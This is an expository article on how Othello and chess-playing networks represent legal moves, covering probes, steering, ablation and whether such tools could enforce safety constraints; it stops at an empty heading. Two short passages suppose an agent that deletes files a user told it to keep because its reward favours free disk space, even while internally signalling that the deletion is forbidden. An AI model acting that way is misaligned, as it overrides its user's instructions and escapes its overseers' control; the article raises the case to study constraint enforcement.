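# How neural networks represent which actions are permitted, and whether those representations can enforce constraints

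## What it means for a network to represent permitted actions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes using examples. Some networks choose actions, such as moves in a board game, steps through a maze or, in the case of language models, commands to a computer. At most steps, some of the actions a network could choose would break a rule. Researchers look inside these networks for information about which actions are permitted, trace how the network computes that information, and alter it to see whether the choice of action changes. The best-known examples are networks trained on records of the board game Othello.

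The subject matters for safety because engineers who can read a signal that an action is forbidden might be able to block the action, or strengthen the signal until the network stops selecting it. Both are attempts at constraint enforcement, which means preventing a forbidden action entirely rather than making it rare. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and controlling it reliably.

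### Three kinds of rule

The word "permitted" can cover three different things. One is a legal move, which is a move that the rules of a game allow in the current position. In chess, a rook that stands between its own king and an enemy rook on the same file is pinned, so it can move along the file but not off it, because that would expose the king. If the enemy rook were elsewhere, the same sideways move would usually be legal, so a player has to know the whole position to judge it.

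An action is valid if its preconditions hold in the current state, so that the environment will carry it out. In a simple simulated house, for example, an agent can open a door only from the square beside it, and the command does nothing from across the room.

A permitted action is one that a rule or instruction allows an agent to take, even if the agent is able to take others. For example, an agent with access to a user's files may still be able to delete last year's accounts after the user has told it not to.

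These differences limit how far a result about one kind of rule applies to another. A network trained on records of legal games has no illegal moves in its training data. To predict the records well, it must give illegal moves very little probability, so training rewards it for learning what is legal, and "legal" and "likely to come next" nearly coincide. An agent that learns by trial and error in the simulated house may well try the door from too far away, unless its designers have added an action mask, an outside filter that sets the probability of invalid actions to zero. The simulation enforces the distance rule whatever the agent has learned.

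A forbidden action, such as deleting certain files, can still be possible, appear in the text that language models learn from, and earn reward. For example, an agent scored on free disk space does better by deleting files it was told to keep. The prohibition may also be given in a single sentence of an instruction, long after training. To comply, the agent has to recognize the rule and give it more weight than the reward for breaking it. A chess network that never plays an illegal move has not faced that conflict, so its record is weak evidence of how an agent that does face it will behave.

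### Reading and changing activations

A network processes an input by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. One such list, h, is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore read the stream between any two layers, or add something to it there and so change the input to the remaining layers.

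A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation. The matrix W and the vector b turn the activation into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. For example, if h = (2, 1), the rows of W are (1, −1) for "legal" and (−1, 1) for "illegal", and b = (0, 1), then the legal score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and the illegal score is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The probe therefore gives "legal" a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

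Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues describe two common sources for v: the weights of a trained probe, and the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. In the example, v = (−1, 1) and α = 1 move the activation from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The scores become −1 and 2, and the probability of "legal" falls to about 5%. The probability had to fall because v points along the probe's own direction. To find out whether the network now plays a different move, a researcher has to run the remaining layers on the altered activation.

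Ablation switches off a component to see what depends on it. If a behaviour gets worse without the component, the component was necessary for it. A companion test keeps a set of components intact and replaces the activity of everything else with activity from a different input. If the behaviour survives, the set was sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning a set of connected components identified with such tests, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained remainder is a serious problem for a safety rule because exceptions may come from it.

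A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations h from a much longer list of numbers, called features, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Researchers name each feature after training by looking at the inputs that activate it, whereas a probe finds only the property they chose to label beforehand.

Linear probes and steering vectors both work best when a network represents a concept along a roughly straight direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this assumption. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) judged the evidence much stronger for its weak version, that some features are linear, than for its strong version, that all are. If a network represents a rule nonlinearly, a linear probe may miss it, and steering along any single direction may disturb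 other concepts.

All these tools are also vulnerable to distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those the network or probe was trained on. For example, a legality probe trained on games between strong players may fail on positions that no sensible player would reach.

### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a network "represents" which actions a rule allows can mean any of four things:

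1. The information can be decoded: a probe can predict from the activations which actions the rule allows.
2. The network uses the information when it chooses an action.
3. Editing the information changes behaviour as intended, without spoiling much else.
4. The information can be depended on for every input, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs that an opponent has picked.

Probe accuracy on fresh examples tests whether the information can be decoded. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing it and checking whether the choice of action changes. To test the claim about editing, a researcher has to predict the new behaviour before making the edit, then compare the prediction with the result. Tests can refute the claim about every input, but they can establish it only if they cover all possible inputs. This last claim resembles soundness, which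 means never producing an invalid next action after a valid history.

Philosophers have asked how many of these conditions the word "represent" requires. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. The first two match decoding and use. The third is disputed, and both *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omit it. But it clearly applies to games. If a network internally records a bishop on the wrong square and then plays a move that would be legal on that mistaken board, the misrepresentation explains the illegal move.

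### Why decoding does not establish use

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method's main weakness to training the probe separately from the network. Researchers first train the network on its own task, freeze it, and collect its activations. They then train the probe to predict a property from those activations, without using the network's original task. A good score therefore shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not whether the property affects the network's output.

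Even a claim about decoding needs care, because the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label, fixed for all its occurrences, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were nearly equal on the real task, but their selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's term for the gap between a probe's real and control scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

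The same worry applies strongly to games. The moves played so far determine the position, and the position determines which moves are legal. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out legality from activations that stored only the list of moves, even if the network had not worked it out itself.

Control tasks are an imperfect remedy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that predicting fixed random labels is a rather trivial task that bears little resemblance to natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov also noted that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to other properties. Board positions seldom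 repeat the way words do, so comparing the network with an untrained copy is a more natural check for them.

A probe can also detect a property that merely correlates with the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on the word's identity, which happens to predict the category. Similarly, a probe for pinned chess pieces might instead detect that a piece stands next to its king.

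Even if a probe accurately reads information that is present in a network, the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately built such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and scored 82.9% on a comparison network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained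 word vectors the networks started with. Among networks of the same design trained on the full data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A more direct test removes the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until no new linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, deleting the direction (1, −1) from (2, 1) leaves (1.5, 1.5), so the probe's two scores differ only by the constant b. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how well it identified words that it could see. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting equally many random directions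 left it at 56.5%, so BERT did rely on parts of speech. Probes could decode where phrases start about as well, with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed word accuracy, which rose to 94.2%.

The network may still use phrase boundaries despite that null result. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers might already have processed them, and a network can hold a second copy of the information that the deletion misses. Probes also sometimes find information that a network does use. Belinkov's review describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues improved a language model's subject-verb agreement by using a probe to change its activations.

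*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides the case most like a broken instruction. On trials where a language model had given the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. An agent could similarly carry a decodable signal that deleting a file is forbidden and delete it anyway. A monitor could still use that signal to raise an alarm, but an engineer could not rely on it to restrain the agent.

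Failure to decode information is also poor evidence that a network doesn't use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. They copied the activations at one object's location from a picture with two objects into a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although a probe could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, the probe decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect. The pattern held across 20 pairs of simple synthetic images in a single trained network. This shows that decoding accuracy and causal effect can disagree, but not how often they do.

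### From use to control

Evidence that a network uses a representation does not guarantee that editing it will control the network's behavior, because other components may compensate for the edit or the edited direction may carry only part of the rule. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and the broader one above it were linearly decodable in all four language models it tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, the directions that often decoded the relation reasonably well only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

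Successful steering also doesn't show that a constraint holds on every input. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one set of inputs may not work on another, and that steering can produce the intended behavior through unintended mechanisms. Average success rates also overstate the reliability of a method that has to work at every step. If steering blocks a forbidden action 99% of the time, and an agent has 100 independent opportunities to take it, the chance of no violations is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance is lower if an opponent can search for inputs on which the steering fails.

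## Reading and editing the board inside Othello and chess networks

One move in Othello can change discs all over the board, so a player who loses track of the position soon can't tell which moves are legal. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 grid. Four discs fill the central squares at the start, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, along a row, column or diagonal. All the discs trapped in this way change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

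In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network could learn to track such a board without seeing one. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for each square outside the centre. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that they turn over.

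Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people, mostly in championships. On games held out of training, the random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether the random-game network had memorised games, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, from its training data and retrained it. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

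### Finding the right labels

Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to label each board square black, white or empty. Labelling every square empty would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate they found at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
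| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training Othello-GPT barely improved the accuracy of linear probes but greatly improved that of nonlinear ones. The nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, so they could not have been computing the whole board from a list of moves that remained in the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

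Labelling discs as black or white turned out to be the problem. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to one arrangement of black and white discs on odd-numbered moves, and to the same arrangement with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move.

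If a network records only whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and which color is moving, a linear probe cannot recover the disc's color. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum is high in both cases where they are equal and low in both cases where they differ. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether they are equal, and Nanda suspected that this was how the original probes had succeeded.

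Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty. On the same network and activations, linear probes then scored 90.9% at the shallowest layer and 99.6% at the best one. A researcher who had tried only black and white labels would have wrongly concluded that the board was not linearly readable.

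A probe's high accuracy could still come partly from the list of moves, since the player who placed a disc often still owns it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this effect by training classifiers on a record of who had placed each disc, with no information about flips. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, the classifiers reached 80% accuracy. The linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached only 74%, so its score was no evidence that the network tracks flips. When squares were labelled mine, yours or empty, the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe about 99%, which Garg calculated as 92% of the possible improvement over the classifiers. This is much stronger evidence that the network computes the position.

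### One edit, step by step

Researchers test whether the network uses the board it computes by changing one square in the activations and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. For example, suppose Black opens at C5 (column C, row 5), which traps and flips the white disc at D5. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and it is White's turn.

1. **Record the normal prediction.** White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6, so a well-trained network gives these three squares nearly all the probability.
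2. **Choose a change.** Suppose the disc on E5 were white. Since White is about to move, this changes E5 from "yours" to "mine".
3. **Apply the rules to the altered board.** E6 becomes illegal, because no black disc now separates it from White's discs in that column. B5 becomes legal, because the black discs on C5 and D5 lie between it and E5. C3 becomes legal too, because D4 lies between it and E5. C4 and C6 remain legal.
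4. **Edit the activations.** The researcher adds the probe's direction for "mine on E5" to the residual stream, leaves the list of moves alone and runs the remaining layers.
5. **Count the errors.** The altered board has four legal moves, so the researcher takes the network's four highest-ranked squares. Each illegal square among them counts as one error, and so does each legal square missing from them.

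If the top four are B5, C3, C4 and C6, the score is zero. If they are B5, C4, C6 and E6, the score is two, because E6 is wrongly present and C3 is missing. A network unaffected by the edit would rank C4, C6 and E6 first, followed by some other square. If that square were also illegal on the altered board, the score would be four.

No legal game can reach this altered board, because after the first move Black always has four discs and White has one. The network therefore can't succeed by recalling what players did in that position. Li and colleagues built a separate set of 1,000 unreachable cases and another of 1,000 that legal play could reach.

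Their edits used the nonlinear probe, which made them more elaborate than the one above. They adjusted the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the difference between the probe's reading and the desired board. They repeated this at five successive layers because later layers can bring back information about the real position. After the edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit.

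Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer. Flipping a disc's colour left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Each illegal square in the top group displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 means that at most one in 20 edited positions had any error.

However, the score uses only the ranking of squares, so an illegal move can keep noticeable probability without counting as an error, as long as every legal move ranks above it. In his earlier case studies, Nanda noticed that newly legal moves tended to receive less probability than moves that had been legal all along.

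### What the edits change

In the example, the vector that the researcher adds describes only the disc on E5. The moves B5, C3 and E6 gain or lose probability because later layers compute legality from the altered board. This fits the account in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), where the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The experiments therefore show that the network represents the board and uses it, but not that it holds an editable list of permitted moves.

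This limits the method's use for enforcing constraints. An engineer could stop White from playing E6 by flipping E5 in the network's internal board, but that would also encourage B5 and C3, which are illegal on the real board. The network would still be following the rules of Othello, but with false information about the position. Many safety rules forbid actions that remain possible, so they have no equivalent of E5 to flip.

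Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc has just been flipped", which can also be edited. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board on which that disc had not been flipped. This edit, too, changes which moves the network treats as legal by changing a fact about the position.

Networks may represent a move's legality directly, in addition to representing the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested for this by replacing one move in each of many games with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A second probe classified each move as legal, on an occupied square, trapping no discs, or legal only for the other player. Its accuracy was 78%, against 25% for guessing. They also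 built a detector that measured how far the activations shifted from move to move, without training it on examples of illegal moves. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time.

These probes classify a move already in the record, so they might flag it, but they do not list the moves available next. Cao and colleagues left editing the signal to future work, so their result is evidence only that the signal can be decoded.

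Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares had large effects too, as one would expect if it were also predicting which legal move a strong player would choose. Editing a disc in that network can therefore change a move's probability for reasons unrelated to the rules.

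### Where edits take effect

The layer where a probe reads the board best is often the wrong place to edit it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took positions with two possible next moves and ran the network after each. They then edited the activations from one move to match the board after the other, and compared the resulting predictions. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two of the eight layers had essentially no effect, although linear probes there read the board with 99.5% accuracy.

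Edits to the last layers probably come too late because the network has already converted the board into scores for moves. Edits made too early probably fail because the network has not finished working out the position. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers, possibly because later layers could still draw on information left from earlier ones. Reading a late layer could therefore be adequate for a safety monitor, but an engineer who wanted to change the outcome would have to edit earlier layers.

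Hazineh and colleagues repeated the experiment on smaller networks. A network with one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the list, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board representation did not change their predictions. This is not very surprising, because no layer remains after the edit to turn the board into legal moves, only the final readout. Still, the result shows that a network can predict legal moves fairly well without first computing the board and then deriving the moves from it. A network with four layers and one head per layer responded to edits much like the full-sized one.

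Even the full-sized network may not always depend on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe read every square correctly with the first layer at which the network's provisional predictions contained exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often as the game went on. They suggested that the network may use a simpler method late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. But editing the network's internal board after move 30 still worked, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edits. The network may therefore make an initial prediction with the simpler method, then use the board to correct it in later layers.

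### Structure shared between squares

A linear probe for the whole Othello board uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels (mine, yours and empty). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether a smaller set of parts could produce all of them. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, which they call a colour. All squares share the same three colour vectors. The probe also learns to convert the network's activation into a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is rₛᵀBf꜀, the product of the square's vector, the matrix and the colour's vector.

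With 52 numbers per square and two per colour, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. A standard compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the saving depends on separating squares from colours. Lee and colleagues also found that the square vectors reflected the shape of the board. Roughly 60% of the vectors most similar to each square's belonged to squares that touch it, far more than in comparison probes trained on artificial activations.

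To edit a square, they replaced its old colour vector with a new one and converted the change in B back into a change in the activations. The predictions then had almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. But they searched over a range of edit strengths for each test case, so the result shows that a suitable edit usually exists, which is weaker than showing that one fixed strength works everywhere. They also don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and colours as separate parts, since a probe can impose a neat structure on information that the network organises differently.

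### Chess networks trained on human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that the edits that worked on the network trained on random Othello games gave poor results on the network trained on human games. Unlike the random games, the human games were played to win, and there were far fewer of them. Karvonen suspected that the shortage of data was the cause and trained networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two human Othello collections.

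The networks received each game as plain text, one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities, either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of piece from either player. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. Strategic play by humans therefore doesn't prevent a network from representing the board accurately. Karvonen changed both the game and the number of examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that a lack of data caused the poor Othello results.

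His edit deleted the piece that the network was about to move. In each of 5,000 positions, he subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square and sampled five moves. Before the edit, 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, and most of the illegal ones moved the deleted piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal.

The edit appears to do more than discourage moves from one square. After the edit, 14.6% of the network's moves were illegal on the real board, compared with 8.0% on the altered one. At least 6.6% of all the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example when the network moved another piece onto the vacated square.

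The edited network also made illegal moves more often, about once in 12 attempts compared with about once in 500 for the unedited network, even when its moves were judged by the board that the edit was meant to create. In one example, deleting a pawn made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength separately for each move, he found one that gave a legal move about 98% of the time, so part of the failure came from using the same strength for every move. In the 8-layer network, editing a single layer succeeded 85.5% of the time at the best middle layer, 7.7% at the first and 42.5% at the last, much like the pattern in Othello.

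*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses a score that captures what rankings miss, the total probability that a chess network gives to choices forming part of a legal move. If a network gives 60% to moving a knight and 40% to legal moves by other pieces, removing the knight from the board without editing the network lowers the score from 100% to 40%. A successful edit to the network should raise it again.

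Before any edit, Davis and colleagues' network, trained on 94 million human games, gave 99.7% of its probability to legal choices. When legality was judged on a board without the piece the network favoured, that share was 41.0%. Subtracting the linear probe's direction for that piece raised the average to 88.8%. Davis and colleagues call this an 88% success rate, but it is an average probability, so about 11% of the probability still went to illegal choices. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as its size.

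In one of their examples, White had advanced a pawn to e4 and Black had replied with a pawn to d5, where White could capture it. The network gave that capture 75.8% of its probability. Davis and colleagues then edited four squares so that Black's pawn stood on e5 instead, blocking White's pawn and making the capture illegal. The capture lost nearly all its probability, and the network gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

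Davis and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders would allow cleaner edits, since their features are supposed to separate concepts that overlap in the raw activations. They built edits from the features in two ways, one using a linear probe's weights and the other using a difference of averages. Both scored about 41%, hardly better than making no edit. Reading the board from the features was also less accurate than reading it from the raw activations. They suggest that the autoencoder's training does not reward dividing activations into individual pieces and squares. They tested one type of autoencoder and two ways of using it, so another design might do better.

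This network's activations were more alike for games that reached the same board through different moves than for unrelated positions, and the difference grew much larger in deeper layers. This is further evidence that the network tracks positions. The connection between the board and the move is weaker in some other chess networks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found signs of only a weak causal link.

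### Limits of the Othello edits

Average scores can hide an edit's unintended effects. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games and flipped the disc on A1 in the network's representation of one position. This should not have changed which moves were legal. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also flipped B2, and the network gave too little probability to B4, a legal move. The directions might overlap because the network stores neighbouring squares that way or because the probe relies on B2 to predict A1. Baldwin judged that flipping ten or more discs this way was infeasible.

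Baldwin also tried replacing the whole board at once. He ran the linear probe's calculation backwards, from a chosen board to a full set of activations, and overwrote the residual stream after one layer. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. When he overwrote an earlier layer, the network mostly rebuilt the real position from the list of moves, while overwriting a later layer erased other information the network needed to choose legal moves. The best results separated legal from illegal moves clearly but not perfectly.

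Reversing the network's signal for whose turn it was had wider effects. When Baldwin did this after the first layer in one game, later layers rebuilt the board from the other player's side, with some mistakes. The network then favoured nearly all the right moves, but gave two illegal ones as much probability as the legal ones.

His last experiment is closer to what a safety constraint would require, because he tried to change which legal moves the network preferred. He generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and, 80% of the time, chose the available move that ranked highest for that corner. He then trained a new network on these games. A probe on this network identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. A probe on the original network, which had never seen such players, reached 93%, so the corner could mostly be inferred from the positions of the discs.

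Editing the preference was much harder than reading it. With some tuning, Baldwin could change the network's top-ranked move, but he could not fully remove its preference for the old corner. The edit also disrupted the network's representation of the board, which later layers gradually restored. When he strengthened the edit, the network gave all moves, legal and illegal, similar probabilities.

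## How a network computes legal moves from the board

After Othello-GPT has computed the state of the board, it still has to compute where the next player may move. A programmer would write one general rule and apply it to every empty square. The rule would check each of the eight directions for discs that the move would trap.

A network could instead learn a separate detector for each local pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty A1 with an opponent's disc on B1 and the player's own disc on C1. For a move to a corner, the line of opponent's discs can be one to six long in each of three directions, which gives 18 patterns. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,036 patterns for the whole board.

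Either design could play without making an illegal move, but testing would soon reveal a mistake in a general rule because it would affect moves all over the board. A mistake in one of a thousand detectors would matter only on boards where the network's output depended on that detector.

### A neuron that detects one pattern

Each layer of Othello-GPT contains 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant, and applies a function called GELU to the result. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by GELU's output and adds the scaled vector to the residual stream.

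Wong (2025) described one such neuron in the first of two blog posts on a network trained to play on a 6×6 board. Its input weights aligned with the probe directions for F2 being empty, F3 holding an opponent's disc, and F4 holding one of the player's own. Its output vector raised the score of F2, which is a legal move whenever all three conditions hold. The neuron that led Nanda to the labels "mine" and "yours" detects the same kind of pattern along a diagonal of the full-sized board.

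The neuron can require all three conditions at once. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each condition that holds adds 4 to the sum, and the constant is −8. When all three hold, the total is 12 − 8 = 4, and GELU outputs about 4. When only two hold, the total is 0 and the neuron adds nothing.

Ten patterns can make F2 legal on this board: three along its column, four along its row and three along one diagonal. Suppose the score of F2 starts at 2 and each detector adds 4 when its pattern is present. One pattern raises the score to 6, and two raise it to 10. After softmax, a square with a score of 6 is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as a square with a score of 2.

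Simple addition scores a move higher if it is legal in two ways rather than one, but a network trained on random games should give every legal move the same probability. The last layer may correct this. When Lin and colleagues switched off pattern neurons in that layer, the probability of the matching move rose by 15% on average, so these neurons normally lower it. They suspected that training towards equal probabilities caused the neurons to do this.

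### The argument for a bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues measured how much of the game such neurons cover by testing each neuron as a pattern detector on 60,000 board positions. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 (numbered from 0 to 7) covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

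The network also seems to work out the state of the board using local rules. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study behind the 2024 post, traces one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. A single neuron in layer 1 makes this change, and it does not apply the rule to similar lines elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, because it can apply when the move did not flip the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers then correct the record.

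Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. This helps predict which moves are legal, since corners are seldom legal early in a game, but it cannot determine whether a particular move is legal. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover a small part of the problem and whose effects add up. They could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

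### Decision trees and ablation

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to a prediction, in this case the neuron's activation. The tests drew on 320 facts about a position: whether each square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's, which square had just been played, and which discs had just flipped. For a neuron like Wong's, a tree could test in turn whether F2 is empty, F3 is the opponent's and F4 is the player's own, and predict a high activation if all three are true. Each path to a high activation is a list of conditions joined by "and". Joining the paths with "or" gives a readable rule for the whole neuron.

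The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 (about 45%) of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The method may miss some rule-like neurons, because each tree could test at most four conditions in a row. A line of three of the opponent's discs between an empty square and the player's own disc involves five conditions.

The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead, especially the ones in layers 5 and 6. The rules therefore capture most of the information that the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

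In a finer test, the researchers checked whether the neurons for one pattern matter mainly when that pattern is present. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with control positions containing only the second. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

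| Effect on the move | Targeted pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% of positions |

The difference between the columns is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The effect was weaker near the centre. Across all 60 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of targeted positions, compared with 1.5% of control positions.

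A legal move's score can fall a long way and still may stay above those of the illegal moves. In one example, the score of D1 dropped from 8.6 to 4.0, which cut its probability relative to the other legal moves to about 1% of its former value. D1 still ranked above the illegal squares, which scored only about 2.2. In another position, the score of D1 fell to 1.6, below some illegal squares. The researchers concluded that other mechanisms, which they had not found, also support legal moves.

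Training may have encouraged such backups. Nanda pointed out that Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundant copies of the same computation. He also saw signs that the last layer offset some of his changes. An ablation can therefore make a neuron look less important than it normally is.

### Where the list of rules falls short

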